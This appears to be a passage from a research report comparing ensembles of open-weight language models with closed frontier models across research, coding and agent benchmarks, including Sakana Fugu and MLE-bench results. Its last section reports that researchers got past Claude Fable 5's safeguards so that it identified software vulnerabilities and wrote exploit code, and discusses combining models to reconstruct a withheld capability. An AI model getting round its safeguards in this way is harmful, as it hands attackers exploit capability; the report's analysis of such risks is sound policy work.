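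The 2026 experiments that used only open-weight models and measured a combined answer mostly used small models. The models in *OrchSLM* and *A Jury, Not an Electorate* had at most nine billion parameters, too small to show whether the best open-weight models can match closed frontier models together. The Conductor's test with an all-open pool used somewhat larger models, but compared them with Claude Sonnet 4, a closed model that was easy to match.

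Testing an ensemble made up only of open-weight models on DRACO would require few changes to the existing tests. An open-weight model such as GLM-5.2 could replace Gemini 3 Flash in the cheap panel, and another could replace Opus 4.8 as judge and aggregator. TrustedRouter has published the tasks, code and grading set-up, so a small team could run this test without building anything new.

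## Does the gain come from different models or from more computing?

An ensemble of several models could score higher than a single model for two reasons. Its members know different things and make different mistakes, and it uses more computing because it produces several answers before it picks one or writes a new one. To separate these effects, a researcher can compare the mixed ensemble with a self-ensemble, which replaces every panel member with a run of the best one and keeps the aggregator and the number of calls the same. If the mixed ensemble scores higher, mixing models helped, but if the self-ensemble does as well, the extra runs are enough to explain the gain.

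Users of closed models can pay for extra runs too. If extra runs explain most of the gain, a test that allows them only for the open-weight models makes the gap between open-weight and closed models look smaller than it is.

### Repeating the best model

*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the six open-weight models from the original mixture of agents. Its method, Self-MoA, keeps the aggregator's prompt but fills it with several answers from one model, which differ because word choice is partly random. On AlpacaEval 2.0, WizardLM-2 8x22B, the best of the six, scored 53.1% alone. With Qwen1.5-110B as the aggregator, one answer from each of the six models gave 59.1%, and six answers from WizardLM gave 65.7%. Both ensembles used seven model calls, six to generate answers and one to combine them.

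The 6.6-point margin may be somewhat high. In Wang and colleagues' 2024 experiments, repeating WizardLM beat the mixed panel by only 2.5 points. WizardLM was also a favourable case for repetition, since it led the next-best model by nine points and every other member lowered the panel's quality.

Li and colleagues then tested questions with checkable answers, using three small open-weight models with different strengths: Qwen2-7B for general knowledge (the MMLU benchmark), DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite for predicting what short programs do (CRUX), and Qwen2-Math-7B for competition mathematics (MATH). They tried 13 mixtures of six answers, varying how many came from each model, with Qwen2-7B as the aggregator. They compared these mixtures with six answers from the best model for each benchmark.

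| Method | MMLU | CRUX | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model, one run | 66.2% | 49.5% | 69.6% |
| Best of the 13 mixtures | 68.9% | 47.0% | 67.6% |
| Self-MoA, Qwen2-7B as aggregator | 69.0% | 50.8% | 68.4% |
| Self-MoA, best model also as aggregator | 69.0% | 52.6% | 69.8% |

Self-MoA beat every mixture on every benchmark, by an average of 3.8 points when the best model was also the aggregator. On CRUX and MATH, even the best mixture scored lower than a single run of the specialist. But extra runs helped little on MATH, where Self-MoA gained only 0.2 points over one run. Qwen2-Math-7B accepts only short prompts, so it combined just three shortened answers, which may have limited the gain.

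### Quality against diversity

To explain these results, Li and colleagues measured the quality and diversity of more than 70 panels, which they created by varying the models and the randomness of their answers. Quality, q, is the members' average accuracy. Diversity, d, is the Vendi score, an estimate of how many really different answers a set contains. They then fitted the ensemble's accuracy t with

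t = αq + βd + γ,

where q and d are in standard deviations, so that α and β are comparable. For quality, α was 2.6 on MMLU, 4.5 on CRUX and 4.7 on MATH. For diversity, β was 1.8, 1.4 and 2.8. Both helped, but a typical difference in quality mattered more than a typical difference in diversity. Together they accounted for 69% to 77% of the variation in accuracy.

The size of α and β depends on the panels in the sample. These three specialists differ greatly in skill on each benchmark (Qwen2-Math-7B scored 27.9% on CRUX, against 49.5% for the coder), so adding another model usually lowered quality a lot. Diversity could help more among equally good models.

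Mixing models did beat repeating a single model in a few of the experiments. Li and colleagues pooled the three benchmarks into one test, in which the type of question was not known in advance and each specialist was best at a third of the questions. Six answers from DeepSeek-Coder, the best all-rounder, averaged 59.7%. Two of the 13 mixtures did slightly better, at 59.9% and 60.0%. On MMLU, they also mixed two models of equal strength, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2-7B. Three answers from each gave 70.7%, more than six from Qwen (69.0%) but less than six from Llama (71.3%). Mixing would therefore have been a good choice for someone who did not know which model to repeat.

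Increasing the number of answers from the same model from 6 to 30 sometimes raised accuracy and sometimes lowered it. After 30 answers from Qwen2-7B, adding answers from Llama 3.1 8B raised accuracy on MMLU by about two points. Adding answers from DeepSeek-Coder, which is five points weaker on that benchmark, lowered it by more than 1.5 points. Adding a second model therefore helped if it was about as good as the first.

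### Mixing and repeating newer models

Tests on newer models broadly agree. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* found that a mixed ensemble beats a self-ensemble when the members of both are equally good and those in the mixed ensemble make different errors. It also found that combining models rarely beats the best single model on tasks with checkable answers. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a majority vote of twelve models scored 88.0% on medical questions, compared with 88.3% for the best model alone. The best possible committee, four models picked after the results were known, reached only 89.4%.

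A mixed panel can beat repeated answers from the best single model if its members are chosen well. *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* (2026) drew its panels from QwQ, Qwen, Llama, Gemini, GPT, Sky, Aya and AceReason models. In one test, a panel of all eight scored 75.7%, below the 78.6% from repeating QwQ, the best model. A panel chosen for how well its members complement one another scored 81.2%, and it contained only Gemini and GPT answers. In another test, without QwQ, mixing all seven models scored 44.1%, above the 38.0% from repeating the best one, and the best selection scored 49.8%.

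The way the answers are combined matters too. *When Agents Disagree* (Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev, 2026) compared three runs of Claude Opus with a panel of Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all closed models, on 42 open-ended tasks such as reviewing code and summarising reports. Three other models (Claude Sonnet, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek V3.2) picked the best answer from each group and then compared it with a single run of Opus. The mixed panel's picks won 81% of these comparisons after a statistical correction, and the picks from the three Opus runs won 51%.

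Much of that advantage came from using the same models to choose the answers and to grade them. With two graders that had not helped choose the answers, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GLM-5, the mixed panel's win rate fell to 61%. The Opus runs scored exactly 50% because the new graders called every comparison a tie. Either the three runs were practically the same, or the graders were not sensitive enough to tell them apart.

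When Claude Sonnet instead blended the mixed panel's answers into one text, the new graders preferred the result to a single Opus run in only 31% of comparisons. Maryanskyy and colleagues conclude that blending wastes the benefit of diversity. But they did not blend three Opus runs, so they cannot tell whether that would have done better than blending the mixed panel's answers. Sonnet is also weaker than Opus, and a weak model can spoil good answers when it blends them.

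Diversity can also come from giving one model different prompts. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) tested this by having one open-weight model check a proof with twelve prompts, each aimed at a different aspect of correctness. For Qwen3.5-35B and GPT-OSS-120B, this worked better on average across the datasets than using the best single prompt twelve times. A self-ensemble that repeats one prompt may therefore understate what a single model can do with the same number of calls.

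### What extra computing achieves with one model

In their main experiments for *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) used only copies of Llama 3.1 70B, an older open-weight model. They tested each method on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, with up to about 20 times the computing of a single answer. Accuracy was 64.3% for one answer, 68.7% for a vote among repeated answers, 70.0% for debate and 71.4% for a layered mixture of agents. Combining text in layers therefore added 2.7 points over voting with a similar amount of computing, without a second model.

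A newer model can also use extra computing for a longer chain of reasoning, so ensembles need to be compared with a single longer run. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave a single run and several ensembles of the same model equal budgets of reasoning tokens. They tested Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions that require linking several facts. With 500 reasoning tokens, a single run beat a group of shorter runs with a judge in all eight comparisons. At nearly all budgets, no multi-agent design was reliably better than a single run.

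Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything one model has in its context, and M the messages it passes to other copies. M is computed from C, so it cannot contain more information about Y:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M).

A model that makes full use of its context therefore loses something by passing on only messages. In practice, models overlook things in long contexts, so splitting up the work can help. The argument also does not cover a panel of different models, because another model may know relevant facts that are not in C.

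Equal budgets can hurt groups of agents even more when the agents have to coordinate. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) simulated customer-service conversations and split the work among an orchestrator, a database agent and a policy adviser, all copies of one model. In the two cases where an earlier rule predicted that a group would help, the group scored 13 and 22 points below a single agent with the same token budget. Without the budget limit, the group at best matched the single agent and used 5.5 times as many tokens.

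In *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?*, Leins, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026) measured how much extra computing such gains require on five newer open-weight models: Qwen 3.6, Gemma 4, GPT-OSS Puzzle 88B, GLM 4.7 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash. They combined each model only with itself and tested it on 200 items each from Codeforces (programming), Lichess (chess puzzles) and AMC (school competition mathematics). In Self-Refine, a model criticises and revises its own answer up to twice. In Best-of-N, it writes three answers and selects one. In Debate, two copies answer, read each other's work and revise, and a fifth call writes the final answer.

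| Method | Calls | Codeforces | Lichess | AMC | Tokens compared with step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task prompt only | 1 | 61.6% | 29.5% | 89.3% | 0.8–1.1 times |
| Step-by-step prompt | 1 | 61.5% | 31.0% | 87.9% | 1 |
| Self-Refine | 2–5 | 66.1% | 30.7% | 89.8% | 1.8–2.1 times |
| Best-of-N | 4 | 65.7% | 33.0% | 90.5% | 2.7–3.8 times |
| Debate | 5 | 63.7% | 31.9% | 89.1% | 3.0–3.4 times |

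The scores are averages over the five models, and the token counts weight output tokens four times as heavily as input tokens, roughly in line with providers' prices. The largest gain over the step-by-step prompt was 4.6 points. Self-Refine and Best-of-N reliably beat that prompt on Codeforces and AMC. No method reliably beat it on Lichess, and Debate did not reliably beat it on any benchmark.

Each correct answer took between 1.41 and 5.88 times as many weighted tokens as with the task prompt alone, depending on the model, method and benchmark. Debate raised GPT-OSS Puzzle's score on Codeforces from 58% to 70% and used 3.5 times as many tokens per correct answer. It raised Gemma 4's score on AMC from 90.5% to 92.5% and used five times as many tokens per correct answer.

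The gains from Best-of-N seem to differ widely between models, but some of the difference comes from the baseline. On Codeforces, Best-of-N scored 18 points higher than the step-by-step prompt for GLM and four points lower for DeepSeek. However, Leins and colleagues had tuned the prompts using DeepSeek, and the step-by-step prompt scored 10 points higher than the plain task prompt for DeepSeek but 10.5 points lower for GLM. Compared with the plain prompt, Best-of-N gained 7.5 points for GLM and 6 for DeepSeek. A mixed ensemble of these models would have to gain more than this before any of its improvement could be attributed to mixing.

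### Splitting OpenRouter's gain

In the June test of OpenRouter's Fusion service on research tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 58.8% alone. When it wrote two reports and combined them, it scored 65.5%, a gain of 6.7 points without a second model. Thomas infers that "a meaningful chunk" of Fusion's gain comes from synthesis, the step in which the aggregator writes the final report.

His scores also allow a rough estimate of how large that part is. When GPT-5.5 replaced the second Opus run and Opus remained the aggregator, the score was 67.6%, or 8.8 points above Opus alone. By this estimate, synthesis accounts for 6.7 of those points (76%) and diversity for the other 2.1 (24%).

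The evidence for this split is weak. The part attributed to diversity is 2.1 points, about the same as the average difference of 2.2 points between OpenRouter's and TrustedRouter's scores for the same single model. Diversity's share of the gain would have been 1% if the self-ensemble had scored a point higher and the mixed ensemble a point lower, and 42% if the reverse had happened.

GPT-5.5 also scored slightly higher than Opus 4.8 alone (60.0%), so replacing the second Opus run with it improved the panel's quality as well as its diversity. The proper control is two runs of GPT-5.5, the better member, with the same aggregator, but OpenRouter did not report one.

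The larger part of the gain, labeled "synthesis", may also have other causes. The second run did its own searches and reading, so the self-ensemble had about twice as much research to draw on. A second run also doubles the number of tool calls allowed, and Thomas suspects that the limit held Opus back. A single run with twice the limit might have gained much of the 6.7 points. Having Opus rewrite a single report would show how much the rewriting contributes by itself.

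*Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?* (Kim, 2026) shows that the share of the gain credited to different models rather than more computing can depend on the chosen baseline. The closed model GPT-5.6 Luna answered 200 FRAMES questions, which require combining several facts. It scored 46.5% with no help and 55.3% when given one other model's answer in a prompt with room for three. It scored 58.7% with three copies of that answer, and 62.0% with answers from Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

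The additional answers account for 6.7 points of the 15.5-point total gain (43%) when measured from the single answer, but only 3.3 points (21%) when measured from the copied answer. With a weaker panel of Solar Mini4, Qwen3.8-Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, they lowered accuracy by 3.7 points relative to the single answer and raised it by 2.7 relative to the copied answer. Both baselines are reasonable, so a percentage for diversity means little without its baseline.

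The split also comes from closed models and may not apply to the cheap panel of Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, which beat DeepSeek alone by 4.4 points. Kimi scored 6.6 points below DeepSeek and Gemini scored 17.2 points below it, and Li and colleagues found that mixing models does harm when they differ by this much. Three DeepSeek runs with Opus as the aggregator might therefore have matched or beaten the cheap panel, but OpenRouter did not test that setup. It would also have removed Gemini, the panel's only closed model.

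### One closed model or several?

Closed models can be combined too, and OpenRouter got its highest scores that way. The following table shows how much of the gap the cheap panel closed relative to each closed system. The panel scored 64.7%, and DeepSeek, the best single open-weight model in the test, scored 60.3% alone. Opus 4.8 is the aggregator in every ensemble, including the cheap panel.

| Closed comparator | Score | Share of the gap closed |
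|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 alone | 65.3% (93 tasks) | 88% |
| Opus 4.8, two runs | 65.5% | 85% |
| Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | 67.6% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.3% | 55% |
| Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 | 69.0% (93 tasks) | 51% |

Against the best closed ensemble, the share is (64.7 − 60.3) / (69.0 − 60.3) = 4.4 / 8.7, or 51% instead of 88%. Closed models may have been able to score higher than 69.0% in June 2026, because OpenRouter did not report results for Fable 5 combined with itself or used as the aggregator.

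Adding more closed models does not reliably raise the score. In May, Thomas reported 66.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 together and 65.9% after adding Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was much weaker at research. The third model improved the reports on academic topics by 2.4 points but worsened those on general knowledge by 2.7.

Comparing an open ensemble with a single closed model makes sense because most users buy a single closed model, and the comparison shows whether they could switch without losing quality. Most users also don't want to assemble a panel or wait for it, and Thomas estimates that a Fusion request often takes two to three times as long as an ordinary one. The 88% figure is the relevant one for this comparison, although it comes from an ensemble that includes closed models.

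Equal spending is the fairer test of what open-weight models can do relative to closed ones, because otherwise the result mixes the models' ability with the size of the budget. But the 51% doesn't come from equal spending either. The cheap panel cost half as much as Fable 5 alone, while the best closed ensemble used a Fable 5 run, a GPT-5.5 run and a synthesis by Opus, so it cost more than twice as much as the cheap panel. The same money could have covered running the cheap panel at least twice and combining the results, but OpenRouter has published no score for that.

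Whether spending is equal also depends on whether it is measured in tokens or money. Tests with equal tokens, like Tran and Kiela's, don't account for the often much lower price of a token from an open-weight model. On the security benchmark CTI-REALM, for example, one run with Claude Opus 5 costs as much as 25 runs with GLM-5.3-flash. A comparison at equal cost therefore favours open-weight models more than one at equal tokens. But prices include profit margins and discounts, and they change often, so a fair comparison should report both tokens and cost for each side.

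## Do the gains hold on coding and other long tasks?

Combining models helps less reliably on long tasks than on answering questions, and it helps most where a program can check the work. The best-known coding scores come from Sakana Fugu, a commercial orchestrator whose June 2026 launch version directed closed frontier models. In a November 2026 experiment, small open-weight models together beat a larger one, but a program scored every attempt and the experiment included no closed frontier model.

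### How errors accumulate

An agent that repairs a large program reads files, edits them, runs the result and edits again. Each action depends on earlier ones, so a wrong guess about the cause of a bug can spoil everything that follows. If every one of n steps succeeds with probability p, and a single failure ruins the task, the agent succeeds with probability pⁿ. For 50 steps,

0.99⁵⁰ = 0.605 and 0.98⁵⁰ = 0.364.

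A difference of one percentage point per step becomes 24 points over the whole task. This may be one reason open-weight models fall further behind on long tasks than on short ones. The formula underestimates the success rate of agents that repair some of their own mistakes.

Small improvements per step also compound over a long task. If three independent models, each right 98% of the time, voted on every step, the vote would be right 99.9% of the time and 94% of tasks would succeed. If the models shared half of their errors, the vote could remove only the other half, and about 60% of tasks would succeed.

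Agents can rarely vote like this, because they seldom choose among the same few actions. One agent might start by searching the code and another by running it, and they soon have different versions of the program. Their finished work is also hard to merge. An aggregator can collect facts from two research reports, but two repairs of one program may change the same lines in incompatible ways.

Tests can restore the benefit of several attempts. If an agent succeeds 36.4% of the time and a program can recognise success, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.364)ᵏ. That is 74% for three attempts and 90% for five. Without a test, a random choice among the attempts succeeds only 36% of the time. Checks during the task also help. If a check catches half of the errors at each step and the agent retries the step when an error is caught, its success rate over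 50 steps rises from 36% to 60%.

In practice the benefit is smaller, because attempts often fail for the same reason and tests can miss faults. Tests can also improve results when a single model makes repeated attempts, so an improvement from using tests does not show that mixing models helped.

### When a team does worse than one agent

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 combinations of model, team design and benchmark. All nine models were closed, from GPT-5-nano to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and each team consisted of copies of one model. Teams and single agents had the same total number of steps, so each team member had fewer steps than a single agent.

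The study tested four team designs. In the independent design, agents work alone and a final call joins their outputs without comparing them. In the centralised design, an orchestrator assigns the work and checks it. In the decentralised design, the agents debate, and the hybrid design combines an orchestrator with direct contact between agents. The table shows how far the teams' average scores were above or below a single agent's.

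| Benchmark | Task | Best team design | Worst team design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Web research | +9% | −35% |
| WorkBench | Office work | +6% | −11% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | −2% | −15% |
| PlanCraft | Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

On Finance Agent, the score rose from 34.9% for one agent to 63.1% for a team with an orchestrator, because the agents could investigate different sources at the same time. On PlanCraft, the score fell from 56.8% for one agent to as little as 17.0% for a team. A single agent makes an object by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting it. A team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, which everyone could already see, and left the only necessary work to a third. Messages between the agents used up much of the budget.

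Results were mixed on a sixth benchmark, Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Independent teams scored 2% higher than single agents, and teams with an orchestrator scored 19% lower. The study's results on the two coding benchmarks are its least certain, with only 20 tasks per combination.

Teams tended to do worse than a single agent when the single agent solved more than about 45% of the tasks. If that pattern holds, teams will become less useful on any given benchmark as models improve. But the 45% threshold is only a rough guide, because the statistical model behind it explains just 37% of the variation in scores.

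Kim, Gu and colleagues also report that independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams with an orchestrator. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how often teams failed. Teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents did.

The study measures the effect of dividing work among copies of one model, so it cannot show whether different models would correct one another's errors. It also does not test the method that looks best on the arithmetic, in which several agents each attempt the whole task and a program picks the attempt that passes. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), which studies teams of agents that build web applications, lists three explanations from earlier work for why larger teams stop helping: redundant output, limited diversity and rising coordination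 overhead. Using different models could reduce the first two problems, but not the third.

### How Sakana Fugu delegates

Sakana AI, the company behind Trinity and the Conductor, developed both into a product. The *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes two versions, Fugu and Fugu Ultra.

Fugu, the faster one, sends each input to a single model, called a worker. It chooses the worker much as Trinity does, but without assigning roles. In a long task, each new tool result is another input, so Fugu can change workers partway through. Sakana AI ran every worker several times on each of a large set of questions and trained Fugu to favor the workers that did best. An evolutionary algorithm then refined Fugu's choices on complete coding tasks, rewarding it only for finishing the task.

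Like the Conductor, Fugu Ultra writes a plan that divides a task among several workers. All workers can use tools, but within a plan each one sees only the results the plan passes to it, not the other workers' actions. This keeps the first worker from setting a direction that the others just follow. Workers can see tool use from earlier plans in the same conversation, so they don't have to repeat it.

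One task required a server for distributing Python software. GPT-5.5 built the server and sent it a request, then concluded from the reply that it was reachable. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the work and found that an old server process was still running and had answered the request. GPT-5.5 used this information to finish the job correctly. The task would have failed without the review, though Sakana AI chose this example itself.

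Sakana AI's own documents suggest that Fugu used only closed models at launch. The technical report names three workers, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all closed frontier models. The launch announcement, *Sakana Fugu*, mentions open models only as a planned addition. However, an article on DeepLearning.AI's website, *fugu blends models task by task*, lists undisclosed open models among those that Fugu can call.

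### Fugu's scores on coding and agent tasks

The table compares both versions with the three workers. SWE-Bench Pro tests models on making changes to real software projects, Terminal-Bench tests them on command-line tasks, and τ³ Banking tests them on customer service for a bank. The other three benchmarks consist of shorter programming problems.

| Benchmark | Fugu Ultra | Fugu | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Source of the workers' scores |
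|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 73.7 | 59.0 | 69.2 | 58.6 | 54.2 | Their developers |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 82.1 | 80.2 | 74.6 | 78.2 | 70.3 | Developers or the benchmark's leaderboard |
| LiveCodeBench | 93.2 | 92.9 | 87.8 | 85.3 | 88.5 | Vals AI, a testing company |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 90.8 | 87.8 | 84.8 | 88.4 | 82.9 | Sakana AI |
| SciCode | 58.7 | 60.1 | 53.5 | 56.1 | 58.9 | Artificial Analysis |
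| τ³ Banking | 20.6 | 21.7 | 20.6 | 20.6 | 8.4 | The benchmark's leaderboard |

Fugu Ultra beat its best worker by 4.5 points on SWE-Bench Pro and 3.9 on Terminal-Bench. These are useful gains on long coding tasks, where the teams in the 2025 study had mostly done worse than a single agent. Fugu Ultra had no lead over its best worker on SciCode or τ³ Banking.

The size of the gain on SWE-Bench Pro is uncertain because different parties ran the tests. Sakana AI used a deliberately simple agent program, while the workers' scores come from their developers, who may have used other software. That difference may also help explain why Fugu scored ten points below Opus 4.8, even though it could have used Opus 4.8 for every task. If the simple program lowers scores, Fugu Ultra's real lead is larger than 4.5 points. Sakana AI ran all the models itself on only one benchmark in the table, LiveCodeBench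 Pro, where the lead was 2.4 points.

The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of combining different models from the effect of using more compute. Fugu Ultra can call several workers in each plan, but Sakana AI compares it with the workers acting alone. Sakana AI doesn't report results for a version of Fugu Ultra in which Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 fills every role.

Sakana AI compares Fugu with Claude Fable 5 in charts, not in the technical report's score table. For each benchmark, the charts use the higher of the scores for Fable 5 and Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model. Neither model was in Fugu's pool. Their scores come from Anthropic where possible and otherwise from leaderboards and testing companies. Sakana AI concludes that Fugu Ultra is about level with the two models overall. Using the higher score makes the comparison harder for Fugu, but small differences mean little because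 the scores come from different sources.

Early users were less impressed. According to The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Fugu orchestrates multiple LLMs to match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos* (2026), the AI researcher Ethan Mollick waited 30 minutes for his usual coding tests and found the results worse than Fable's. Another user had Fugu Ultra build a copy of a video game in 22 minutes for $7.32. Opus 4.8 took 79 minutes and cost $37.85, but he preferred the Opus version. Several users praised Fugu's code reviews. These are single trials, but they give some reason to doubt that parity on benchmarks means parity in everyday use.

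### Open models in later versions of Fugu

Sakana AI has since added open models to Fugu. Its July update, *Announcing Fugu-Ultra v1.1 and Claude Code interface for Fugu*, still described a pool of the latest frontier models and reported gains of up to 7.9 points. In August, the company announced that it would add Nvidia's open Nemotron models, and on 11 September it published *Introducing Fugu Max and Fugu Ultra v2* (2026).

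Fugu Max is a cheaper version with many open-weight models in its pool, including Nemotron. Sakana AI reports that it had the best overall score on six benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench 2.1, when compared with similarly priced models such as Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. This comparison does not show that Fugu Max matches the most capable closed models.

Fugu Ultra v2 scored 48.3 on Chartography, a test of reading charts, where Fable 5 scored 29.5. It also scored 74.3 on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark. Its model pool excludes Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra but could include other closed models. Sakana AI calls the pool "open and specialized" but does not list its members.

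Sakana AI's product page, *Sakana Fugu multi-agent system as a model*, says the choice of models is proprietary, so customers can't find out which ones Fugu uses. They can exclude models from the basic Fugu, but the pools of Fugu Ultra and Fugu Max are fixed. The published scores therefore come from an unknown mix of open-weight and closed models, and none of them shows what the open-weight models achieve without the closed ones.

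### Five small open-weight models with an automatic grader

Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *Diversity over Scale*, tested an ensemble made entirely of open-weight models. Five models with 8 to 12 billion parameters improved machine-learning programs for MLE-bench Lite, a set of 22 competitions from the data-science site Kaggle. The tasks include predicting taxi fares, classifying images and cleaning up scanned documents. Each run had 200 rounds:

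1. All five models receive the task, the best program so far with its author's notes, and a log of recent crashes.
2. Each model writes a complete new program.
3. A grader runs the five programs on practice data. The best one replaces the current program if it scores higher.

After the last round, the surviving program was scored once on separate test data. In each competition, every competitor started from the same program. The single models used the same procedure, with one new program per round.

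| Run | Average share of the starting error removed | Medals | Cost per competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of the five small models | 38.1% | 4 | $1.42 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 27.6% | 3 | $0.41 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 13.7% | 3 | $0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.3% | 2 | $0.39 |
| Ministral 8B | 7.8% | 3 | $0.39 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.5% | 2 | $0.24 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.4% | 2 | $0.58 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B-A10B | 41.4% | 6 | $1.90 |

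In the median competition, the ensemble's result was 16.7% better than that of Llama 3.3 70B and 7.1% worse than that of Qwen 3.5 122B. The gain over Llama 3.3 70B is less impressive because that model was no better than Llama 3.1 8B in the median competition. Coming close to Qwen 3.5 122B at 75% of its cost is more notable.

The ensemble beat its best member, Qwen 3.5 9B, in 13 of 20 competitions, but this could be chance. If the two were equally good, a result at least this lopsided would occur 26% of the time. Against whichever small model did best in each competition, the ensemble won 12 of 21, which is even weaker evidence of a difference. Still, the best small model varied between competitions, and the ensemble did about as well without anyone having to know in advance which model that would be.

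The ensemble also wrote 1,000 programs per competition, while each single model wrote 200. Nananukul and Kejriwal did not test five copies of Qwen 3.5 9B or give it 1,000 rounds, so the extra programs may explain some of the gain. Qwen found 2.7 improvements per 100 programs, compared with 1.4 for the ensemble. But 86% of Qwen's rounds were in stretches of at least 20 without progress, so more rounds might not have helped much. The ensemble also matched Qwen's final average after spending 63% of what Qwen's whole run cost. Each system had only one run per competition, which adds to the uncertainty.

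The mixture itself seems to have helped. In the ensemble, 59% of improvements built on a program by a different member. In the taxi competition, the starting program only copied the sample answers. Ministral wrote the first working model in round 31, Gemma gave it more training data three rounds later, and Gemma, Qwen and Llama refined it. The final program beat those of all seven single models, including the two large ones.

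The grader makes weak members useful. Only about 9% of Ministral's programs in the ensemble ran, yet the model contributed 21% of the total improvement. The grader discards its failures, which waste only a few cheap calls, and keeps its rare good ideas. In a vote, such a model would mostly add wrong answers.

The result was similar on a second task, making a program run faster on a simulated processor. The ensemble cut the running time by 11.1% with one kind of feedback and 8.3% with another, while none of its five members cut it by even 0.01% alone. The members' separate runs produced about as many programs in total as the ensemble did, so the number of programs alone cannot explain the difference. Qwen 3.5 122B, which was not in the ensemble, cut the time by 30.5% with the first kind of feedback and not at all with the second, which suggests that single runs can vary widely.

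None of the models compared with the ensemble is a closed frontier model. As a rough comparison, Nananukul and Kejriwal note that the best agents with frontier models win medals in up to 80% of the MLE-bench Lite competitions. The small ensemble won medals in 18%, and in two competitions the starting program was already good enough for a medal. But the frontier agents had 12 to 24 hours per attempt, while the ensemble's programs ran on a laptop without a graphics processor.

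### Tasks lasting hours

Sakana AI's longest test with published numbers took about 14 hours per run and used the June version of Fugu Ultra, with its closed workers. In each run, an agent made 123 successive attempts to improve the training of a small language model, keeping only changes that reduced the model's prediction error. Each system completed three runs. Fugu Ultra's average final error was 0.9774 bits per byte, and the best single model's was 0.9781. That difference is smaller than the typical variation between runs of the same system (0.0019 for Fugu Ultra and 0.0011 for the single model), so it does not show that orchestration helped.

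The MLE-bench experiment is the closest available evidence for ensembles made only of open-weight models. Its 200 rounds allow a long search, but no model has to carry out a long chain of dependent actions. Each model writes one program at a time, and the grader prevents a bad program from becoming the basis for the next round. Errors therefore cannot accumulate as they do when an agent reorganises a large codebase or works through a computer network, where a wrong move may be impossible to undo. Many tasks of this second kind also give no reliable score until the end.

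None of these experiments compared an ensemble of the largest open-weight models, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3, with a closed frontier model on work lasting hours, so it is unknown how much of the gap such an ensemble would close. The experiments also didn't compare a mixture of these models with repeated runs of the best one at equal cost. Sakana AI could test an all-open pool fairly easily because Fugu can exclude models or providers without retraining, according to its technical report. The most informative experiment would run the same tasks with and without automatic tests, since the benefit of several attempts depends heavily on recognising the one that worked.

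## Can combining models defeat a decision to withhold a capability?

A developer or government can withhold a dangerous ability by keeping the most capable models away from some or all users. Combining models could undermine this decision in two ways. People might build a substitute for the withheld model from models that are still available. Or a released model might be more dangerous when combined with other models than when tested alone, and pass a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or regulator requires safeguards or withholds a model.

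Replacing a withheld model with a combination of others had a public test in June 2026, when the US government restricted Anthropic's newest models and two companies advertised combinations as similar in quality. It is harder to tell whether released models cross capability thresholds when combined, because developers mostly test them one at a time.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Three days later, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from both models, inside and outside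 the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone but kept its other models available.

The order gave no details of the security concern, which Anthropic later traced to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports that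 the order also confused many people in AI and cybersecurity, who asked what made the models it covered uniquely risky.

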